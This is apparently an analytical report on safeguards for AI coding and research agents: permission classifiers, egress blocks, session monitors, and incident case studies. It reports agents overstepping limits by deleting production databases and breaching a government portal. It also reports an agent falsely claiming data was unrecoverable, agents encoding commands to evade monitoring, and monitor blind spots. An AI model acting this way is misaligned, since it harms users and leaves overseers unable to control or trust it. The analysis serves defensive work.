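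Adding a kernel control helps more. The harness placements checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the eight remaining actions. Running both might have covered 14 of the 15, but the team did not test them together. The checks would also differ in kind. The shop could limit a refund by its amount, but it could judge a file write only by the file's name and the program writing it.

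### Blocking outgoing traffic by default

With *default-deny egress*, the network blocks every outgoing connection except those to listed destinations. The shop's agent might be able to reach only the model API and the gateway. In the guardscope test, the block stopped both direct connections, according to the kernel sensor.

The block works without any analysis of the action and applies to whichever program opens the connection. A background process inside the same restricted network can still change a local file but cannot send it to an unlisted address. The reasoning behind such designs, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), is that most lasting effects an agent can have eventually need an outgoing request. The survey lists only one paper in this category.

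Engineers can enforce the block below the agent's own software. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) does this with operating-system rules that make the kernel block any network route around the system's check, and tests the rules with a real agent framework.

Designs differ in how much of the permitted traffic they read. The filter in *Steerability via constraints* (2026) matches only host names. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026) reads each request inside the encrypted connection, so its rules can distinguish between pages and between kinds of request. The proxy also has an audit mode, which logs the requests it would have refused.

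Settings meant to block traffic need to be tested. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service that runs agents in isolated containers, checked six containers labelled "egress-denied". All six reached the internet, because the software that created them had never installed the block. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), each sandbox tries at startup to reach three addresses that should be unreachable, and the run stops if the sandbox reaches any of them.

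Restrictions also make agents less useful. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without a strict setup that combined a list of permitted network destinations, a mostly read-only file system and reduced privileges. Every agent did worse under the restrictions, with success falling by up to 18.3 percentage points and cost rising by up to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible. The study did not test the network list alone, so the list's own effect is unknown.

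### The share of a live agent's actions

The guardscope test used fixed actions, so it cannot show how often a working agent takes each path. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded 253 actions in which Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried to change something. Of these, 93 (36.8%) never reached Auto Mode's classifier.

Anthropic says that, by design, fixed rules allow most actions before they reach the classifier. These include edits to files in the project folder, which developers can normally review and reverse. In the test, some of those files held working records, such as a list of stored objects, so an edit could itself cause damage. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent used whatever tool was available and was not trying to evade the classifier.

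Coverage limits what accuracy can achieve. Let $c$ be the share of dangerous actions that reach a check, and $f$ the check's own false-negative rate. The share that gets through overall is

$$(1 - c) + c f$$

Of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, 91 reached the classifier, so $c$ was 64%. The classifier missed 70% of those 91, and 81% of the 142 got through. A perfect classifier in the same position would still have let through the 36% that never reached it. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous and the product was an early version, so these rates do not describe ordinary use, but the formula applies to any check.

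Measured coverage also depends on which actions the team counts. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a monitor scores one of three risky steps, so coverage is 33%. The two steps it misses are a money transfer and a deletion. If the team counts only steps that change something, coverage falls to zero.

Several actions can also reach a control as a single item. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) gave an agent a tool that runs a script of many operations in one call. The agent sent 85.6% of its 1,283 actions through this tool, and the harness and the gateway each logged a script as a single call. In guardscope's terms that call was checked, but a rule that counts refunds would have counted one where the script issued 20.

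Theodoro also studied how to estimate the number of actions missing from every log. The method compares the logs with the final state of the system, such as the changed records and sent emails. If the logs contain $n_1$ actions, the final state shows $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the shop's logs contain 80 actions, its database and outbox show 60, and 48 appear in both. The estimated total is 100 actions. The two sources together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both. The estimate assumes that an action missing from the logs is as likely as any other to appear in the database or outbox.

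In a test where logging components actually crashed and restarted, the estimated range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of data problems, and counting those as failures would put the result just under the study's 90% target. Without the final state, the range contained the true number in only ten of the 277 runs. The method did worse with the script tool. When no log listed the individual operations, the range contained the true number in only 76% of simulated trials, and nothing in the estimate indicated a problem. The shop therefore has to know which paths its agent can take before it can rely on the count.

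## Evidence from deployed systems: human approval, automatic approval and later review

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Each request was a control point where a careful user could have stopped almost anything the agent proposed. Hall reported in *PSA* (2026) that on 14 August Anthropic made Auto Mode the default for most subscribers, so a classifier now decides instead of the user. Anthropic published figures on how well people and the classifier had each performed.

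### People approve almost everything

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93%. The company attributes the high rate to *approval fatigue*, in which people asked to approve many similar requests stop reading them.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless, and a fully attentive user who saw three bad ones in every hundred would also approve 97%. Anthropic's evidence that inattention is the problem comes from plans, which Claude Code can show the user before it starts a task. Users reject 39% of these, which suggests that they do object when a request seems worth reading. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe one because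 they prefer a different approach.

Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every Python command, which in practice permits almost anything, because a Python script can run other programs. About 62% of users had either switched off all prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off, and human review covers none of the actions in those sessions.

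### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic then tested people directly, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text differed, so approving it did no damage.

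The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto Mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto Mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto Mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Using human approval and Auto Mode together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than Auto Mode alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Those commands were probably harder for people to catch too.

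Testers showed clear signs of fatigue. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more other prompts, while Auto Mode's rate stayed about the same.

The study has several weaknesses. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether a seventh of the testers are careful or all of them pay attention a seventh of the time. A second reviewer would help much more in the second case. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it doesn't say how many harmless commands Auto Mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

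These problems seem unlikely to reverse a gap of 75 percentage points, though the gap could well be smaller among developers working on their own projects. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes often about attacks on AI agents, accepts the main finding. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that Auto Mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

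Nobody has run this experiment on refunds. The furniture shop's supervisor might do much better than 13.6%, since she sees fewer requests and each one involves money. But if she approves 60 refunds a day and almost never refuses one, her record looks the same as that of someone who has stopped reading. The shop can check by copying the experiment. It would occasionally show her made-up refunds that she should refuse, make sure the payment worker ignores them, and count how many she catches.

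### What the classifier reads

Auto Mode's classifier does not check edits to files in the project folder or calls to read-only tools, such as file search. The user's own rules also run before the classifier, but Auto Mode ignores rules so broad that they would let any code run, such as a rule allowing every Python command. Otherwise, the commands that can do the most damage would never reach the classifier. Anthropic concedes that its list of these broad rules will always be incomplete. The classifier checks the remaining actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and changes to files outside the project folder.

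It works in two stages. In the first, a model reads the conversation and outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the output is no, the call runs. If it is yes, the model reads the same text again and reasons at length before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so only the few that look suspicious need the slower, more compute-intensive reasoning. The second stage also needs less computation than a fresh reading would, because its input is nearly identical and the server can reuse most of the work from the first.

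The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Claude Code removes the agent's own comments and the results of its tools. An agent about to delete a folder might write that the user had already agreed to it, and the classifier might accept this as true. Outsiders can plant instructions in tool results, so removing the results makes the classifier hard to attack that way. Anthropic also tried other combinations, and the classifier did worse on real cases of overreach when the comments and results were included. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

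The drawback is that the classifier often cannot determine where an argument came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job `abc123`, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent got that ID from a lookup or guessed it. By August, Anthropic had restored some of the missing context from sources that the agent's comments can't influence. For instance, the classifier's input now includes a list of any unsaved code changes that a command might discard, and whether an upload's destination is public or private.

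When an agent gives a task to a sub-agent, the instruction appears in the sub-agent's conversation as if it were the user's message, so whatever the first agent asked for would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while the real user's messages are still available. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier checks its whole history and can attach a warning to the results, but doesn't withhold them.

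### What happens after a denial

A denied call comes back to the agent as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process.

Because an agent can try again after a denial, false alarms cause little disruption. A wrongly blocked agent usually finds another route without human help. But an agent attempting a dangerous action also gets more than one try. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier (the miss rate in Anthropic's March test), at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because real attempts resemble each other, but the added risk from repeated attempts is why the limit on denials matters.

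The fallback returns the decision to the people who did so badly in the experiment. A user who has just read about three blocked calls is presumably more alert than one facing the fiftieth routine prompt, but Anthropic gives no figures on how users behave after the fallback.

### Ten dangerous calls in 10,000

In March, Anthropic reported error rates for the classifier on three sets of calls:

| Set of calls | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
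|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In the overreach cases, the agent was trying to do what the user wanted but went further than the user had allowed. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it is based on only 52 cases. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

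Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and ten of them are dangerous. The classifier misses 17% of the ten, or 1.7 on average, and blocks the other 8.3. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless calls, or about 40. Of about 48 blocks, 40 are therefore false alarms.

In general, if a share $p$ of calls is dangerous, $a$ is the false-positive rate and $f$ is the false-negative rate, then the share of blocks that are false alarms is

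$$\frac{(1-p)\,a}{(1-p)\,a + p\,(1-f)}$$

The result depends heavily on $p$, which nobody has measured well:

| Dangerous calls in 10,000 | Missed | Correctly blocked | Wrongly blocked | False alarms among all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 40 | 98% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 40 | 83% |
| 100 | 17 | 83 | 40 | 32% |

The same arithmetic explains why there is a second stage. If ten calls are dangerous, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 849 harmless calls and miss an average of 0.7 dangerous ones. Adding the second stage removes about 800 false alarms and lets roughly one more dangerous call through. That is probably a good tradeoff for a programmer who would otherwise turn the system off, but it might not be for a bank, which could use only the stricter first stage and have a person review the calls it flags.

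Blocks alone are also poor evidence that a check is useful. Gusto, a payroll company that uses Auto Mode, reports at least one denial in about 10% of its sessions, and Anthropic cites this as a sign that the classifier is "doing real work". But false alarms could account for the whole figure, because at a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one denial.

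### Why the miss rates differ so much

Auto Mode has been through several other tests, and its miss rate ranges from a few per cent to most of the dangerous actions:

| What the classifier had to catch | Missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic leaks of data, March 2026 | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after repairs | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the study of testers | 11% |
| Real overreach, March 2026 | 17% |
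| Overreach on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in the test by Ji and colleagues | 70% |

Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the actions themselves. Still, the order fits Anthropic's account of the errors. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. When one user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, the classifier took this as permission for a *force-push*, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The right decision on an ambiguous task depends almost entirely on consent, which hardly matters when a command is bad whoever asked for it. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

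Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks it had withheld. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because the test attacks had been withheld, this result is more convincing than the perfect scores reported by developers who wrote their rules and tests together.

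Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection in Auto Mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. This test provides less evidence about the classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with every permission check switched off. The models themselves resisted the attacks, which Trajectory Labs had developed against an older Claude model, so the classifier had almost nothing left to prevent.

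The same test's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show the effect of an automatic reviewer more clearly. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and in 5.83% with Codex's automatic review switched on. OpenAI released a new version of that review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

Willison wants more independent confirmation, and describes an attack that he thinks no version of Auto Mode could stop. A software package's test instructions include a step that downloads a second package to fetch some files, and the second package steals the user's data. Each command looks like ordinary setup, and the classifier never reads the harmful code. Willison recommends running agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm. The egress blocks and narrow credentials described earlier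 would help for the same reason.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Tests with planted commands can't show how often users come to harm, so Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a company's live database would score 7 for severity.

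Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in Auto Mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic checked.

Because users chose their own mode, the comparison can't establish that Auto Mode prevents more than half of serious accidents. People who work on live databases may have kept manual approval because their work was risky, and then had more accidents for the same reason. The opposite bias is also possible, if cautious people chose manual approval and would have had even more accidents without it.

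The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, of which 24 contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 Auto Mode sessions and 381 manual ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't publish the real totals, so readers can't rule out something similar.

Anthropic could settle the question with a randomised trial, assigning new users to one mode or the other and counting serious harm across all their sessions. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's finding that business customers who adopted Auto Mode complete about 25% more code changes, since keen users may have adopted it first.

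### From code to other work

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that from the following week, Auto Mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It added that the safety data in its August article apply specifically to Claude Code.

The classifier may do just as well in the new apps, but the published rates don't show that. A programmer's project folder normally keeps old versions, and the classifier's default rules are largely about programmers' mistakes, such as overwriting shared code or searching a machine for passwords. An assistant that answers email or books travel acts on other people, and most of its mistakes can't be undone by restoring an old version. Consent is also likely to be vaguer in everyday requests than in programming tasks, and the classifier has done worst at judging consent. Even for Claude Code, Anthropic recommends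 that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Review after the session

OpenAI has used a different kind of control, review after the session, on its own staff's coding agents. IT Brief Australia describes the system as it was in March 2026. A monitor running on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed a session within 30 minutes of its end, gave any suspicious behaviour a category and a severity, and passed it to people. The monitor read the whole conversation, including tool calls and the agent's private reasoning.

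The half hour began when the session ended. If an agent worked for eight hours and did something harmful in the first ten minutes, the review could arrive more than eight hours after the action. The lag for estimating how many bad actions finish before anyone stops them is therefore the rest of the session, plus the half hour, plus the time a person needs to respond.

OpenAI said in March that the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the remainder came mainly from unusual or local setups. This is far better coverage than the gateways and harness checks in the previous section achieved, partly because the monitor only observes. But 99.9% is a share of traffic, and the monitor covers a smaller share of dangerous actions if agents in the unusual setups are more likely to misbehave. A complete conversation can also leave out what a script or background process did afterwards.

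The monitor found that some agents had written commands in an encoded form that got around monitoring, and that others had tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI reported no case of an agent scheming for goals of its own. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, but employees report only what they notice, so it is hard to tell how much the monitor missed. A model that reviews sessions by a copy of itself may also share the agent's blind spots or, in the worst case, cover for it. OpenAI reduces this risk, but does not remove it, by running several monitors over each session, some of them older models.

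In a three-week outside test, METR and Redwood Research found a number of new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on 21 July (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

By October the system had several layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists in order: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model while it is working. OpenAI's probes run at every token the model produces and pass suspicious cases up for closer examination. Like Auto Mode's two stages, this saves money by running a cheap check on everything and expensive ones only on what it flags. OpenAI now also monitors every reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and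 error, and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

The probes can also raise an alarm before the model has finished writing a tool call, but the alarm stops the call only if the harness waits for someone to respond to it. A monitor that runs after a session ends can't prevent any action in that session.

### What each kind of review can do

Anthropic's classifier never receives the agent's explanations, while OpenAI's monitor receives even the agent's private reasoning. Both choices suit their purpose. An agent could try to persuade a check that decides whether a call may run, and that check can judge a dangerous command without knowing the motive. An investigation needs the motive, because a harmless-looking action may be one step in something worse. Anthropic notes that a rule about actions can still catch a model that hides its intentions, and that a model's reasoning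 can still reveal its intentions when its actions look innocent.

A later reviewer also has more information and more time. It can examine the whole session and detect that an agent made ten small refunds to one customer, each of which looked reasonable when it was made. It can spend ten minutes on a case, which would be too long for an agent waiting to run a command. A false report doesn't disrupt the agent's work, but somebody has to read it. At Auto Mode's false-positive rate, 10,000 calls would produce 40 false reports, and there is no reason to think that the people reading them are immune to the fatigue that affects people who approve commands.

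But later review can't prevent the actions it examines. In the example of ten dangerous calls, the classifier lets 1.7 through on average. If a later review caught 80% of those, only about 0.3 would go unnoticed, but all 1.7 would already have run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly lists blocking safeguards and sandboxes alongside monitoring.

Later review improves future blocking. Anthropic measured its classifier on 52 real cases, some of which came from sessions that someone had flagged only afterwards. Without that review, Anthropic would have had fewer real mistakes to test against and a less reliable estimate of how many the classifier misses. A shop with no data on its agent's mistakes could start by holding every refund for approval, later review a random sample of the approved ones, and use the errors it finds to decide which refunds a classifier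 can safely release.

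## Incident reports: where an action could have been stopped

### Replit: an agent with access to live data

Replit is a service where people build and run apps with an AI agent. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days when it deleted his database of executive contacts, according to a press article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Tom's Hardware reported that this happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the program. The agent had been instructed to observe the freeze, but no software enforced it.

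Developers normally keep a *development* database for experiments and a *production* database for the data that real users depend on. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, admitted that an agent working in development had deleted production data. The app, the agent and the database were all on Replit's platform, so Replit could have separated the two databases itself.

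The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. He tried anyway and got his data back. The Stack called the affair a storm in a teacup and criticised Lemkin for believing the agent. He lost nothing permanently, but a more trusting user might have given up on a working backup. People need a way to restore data that doesn't depend on the agent's advice.

Within days, Replit began separating development and production databases automatically. It also announced a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking their live code. Replit now says in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database.

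The agent can still change the production database in one indirect way. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies any changes to the structure of the development database to the production database, including deleted columns and tables. If the furniture shop built its refund system on Replit and the agent removed the `approved_by` column during development, publishing the app would remove that column from the live records. Publishing is now the control point, and it protects the data only if the person publishing knows what the agent changed.

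### PocketOS: a token that crossed from test to production

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding program Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in the company's separate test environment, called staging, according to the AI Incident Database. The agent decided to fix a problem by deleting a *volume*, a disk at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the production database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single API call deleted the database and all its volume-level backups.

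The agent sent the call straight to Railway's API. Shortened, it looked like this:

```
POST /graphql/v2
Authorization: Bearer [token]

volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident. The agent had found the token in a file on the user's machine, and the API accepted it just as it would have accepted one from a deployment script. A gateway in front of the agent's MCP tools would not have received the agent's request to the API.

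The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, which a user could limit further to one environment, and a token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume. But a summary of Crane's post on bubbles.town reports that someone had created this token to manage web domains. If those domains belonged to the live app, the token needed access to production. Even a narrower token might then have been able to delete the volume, because Abdelwahab describes no way to limit account, workspace or project tokens to particular operations. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, but it designed that option for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

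Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. He objected that Railway's API required no confirmation, that Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data, and that its tokens worked across environments. Railway concedes part of this, with Abdelwahab writing that its process for creating tokens didn't make the right scope obvious and led users towards one with too much access.

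The two sides disagree about the backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable in Railway's interface, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway did restore all the data, which supports its account. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway's first replies had suggested it couldn't recover anything. PocketOS therefore started rebuilding its records by hand. The backups did little to shorten the outage, which Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts at 30 hours.

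Railway already had a control that would have helped. When a person deleted a volume in its dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data, but when a program sent the same request through the API, Railway erased it immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API and now also delays the deletion of backups.

Someone still has to notice the deletion within the 48 hours. PocketOS noticed quickly because its customers could not work without the database, but if a rarely used archive is scheduled for deletion on a Friday afternoon, a company might not miss it until Monday, after the delay has ended on Sunday. The delay works better if the system alerts a person whenever a program schedules a deletion in production.

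Railway also recommends that agents use its MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and needs no token on disk. An agent could still use an old token left in a file or delete the wrong thing with an approved tool, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. In a single unconfirmed report, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the customer johanstivenrengifo said that they asked Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error, and that the agent then deleted a database and the disk that held its data. According to Abdelwahab, the built-in agent now holds all destructive operations for the user to review.

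### Claude's security tests: a network that nobody had checked

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computers. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information from a machine on a test network. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents, involving seven test runs, in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. All the prompts said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open in environments built by an outside testing company, Irregular.

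The models ran commands in the test environment, and those commands could reach the internet. A check in the harness could not simply forbid attacks, because attacking was the task. Anthropic had also switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that it adds to released models, to measure what the models could do. That left the network boundary to keep the exercise away from real companies. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its single layer of defence.

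Nobody had verified the isolation layer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. AAP reported that Irregular also gave OpenAI's agents internet access through a misconfiguration, so two AI companies had wrongly trusted the same supplier's isolation.

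Alerts were missing too. One of the four incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. It found the other three in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. At first, Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations affected by those three incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

An outside service did react in one case. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had downloaded and run it.

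Finding the incidents afterwards was also difficult. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access, including the one from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that were flagged. The review found no further cases of similar severity.

Anthropic changed several controls:

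- Security tests now run without internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model's API, and the API key stays outside the test environment.
- Testers have to verify this configuration before each evaluation.
- A classifier looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Prompts have to state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts about the environment.

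The change to the prompts matters because the false statement gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Claude Mythos 5, for example, had kept going despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet.

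Anthropic also checked whether its other controls would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions live | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cybersecurity classifiers released with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto Mode's classifier | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Caught two, missed Claude Mythos 5 |

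The last kind of monitor failed because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. This failure supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's comments from Auto Mode's classifier, although that classifier would also have missed one incident. The live monitors' good result is less surprising because Anthropic built them in response to these incidents.

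Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. This is likely, because the models used an open connection and didn't have to break out. But isolation can also fail. The OpenAI models whose escape prompted Anthropic's review had been in an isolated environment and got out through a previously unknown flaw.

### The Medicare portal: 83 days before a warning

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicines in Australia, a web research task that required an internet connection. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents released in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public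 data.

The damage appears to have been small. According to *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026), OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and file names. It had also created a small test file on the server. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that investigators had no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

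The agent acted through web requests to a public portal. It ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and no control blocked its outgoing requests. Default-deny egress might not have helped, because a list of allowed sites for research on Australian health spending could easily have included this portal. A proxy that read the requests might have distinguished an ordinary lookup from an attempt to get into the server. OpenAI could also have given the agent a tool that only searches and reads published pages.

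The portal was the last control point, and it had a vulnerability. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, could have fixed the flaw without knowing anything about AI agents, but it didn't learn of it for almost three months:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
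| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, in a retrospective review of billions of runs. Better monitoring could have shortened that. The 29 days it then took to report the breach are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew about it and the flaw was presumably open to anyone else who found it. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours until a daily check. A company needs a named contact who will read an alert like this at once.

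OpenAI announced a new framework in September for tracking, investigating and disclosing such incidents. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) welcomed it but noted that it remains internal and voluntary. The Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review and plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). Faster reporting would have let Services Australia repair the portal sooner, but it would not have stopped the agent's requests. OpenAI's wider monitoring of its training and evaluation runs has a better chance of stopping such requests, if the monitor can interrupt a run.

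OpenAI's own search for incidents was also incomplete. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the research lab Transluce used data on the open web to find more activity on US government sites, some of it by agents that appeared to come from OpenAI. In October, OpenAI disclosed two more incidents that it rated "critical" and had taken months to discover or disclose, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

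OpenAI's framework also covers cases in which models evaded oversight. An agent's account should therefore not have permission to edit the agent's network rules, switch off its monitor or delete its logs.

### What a case report can establish

One incident is enough to prove that a gap exists. The April 2026 incident at Railway showed that a single API call with a token from a forgotten file could delete a production volume. Railway could close that gap without knowing how often it caused harm.

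How often such incidents happen is much harder to learn. The public heard about PocketOS because its founder wrote a widely read post, and nobody has counted the agents that had access to similar tokens and never misused them. Collections of incidents don't solve this. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers cheating in METR's own tests, but includes only the cases its staff found most interesting. Of the 24 incidents it took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. That split probably reflects which companies publish detailed reports more than whose agents misbehave.

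Anthropic's first review comes closer to giving a rate, with six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But the 141,006 were runs in which Claude *could* have obtained internet access, and the share may have been far higher among those where the connection was actually open.

Case reports are also weak evidence that a different control would have worked. If Railway's API had required confirmation, the agent might have confirmed the deletion itself. Asking a person to approve it might not have helped either, since the testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown. The 48-hour delay looks safer because it doesn't require anyone to make the right decision in the moment, but nobody has rerun the incident with the delay in place.

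Anthropic ran its monitors on the recorded incidents. This shows whether a monitor would have flagged what the model did, but not whether the model would have tried something else after a block. Even without a block, the same situation can end differently. In one incident, an internal research model realised that its target was real and stopped by itself, but when Anthropic restarted it from points in that transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns.
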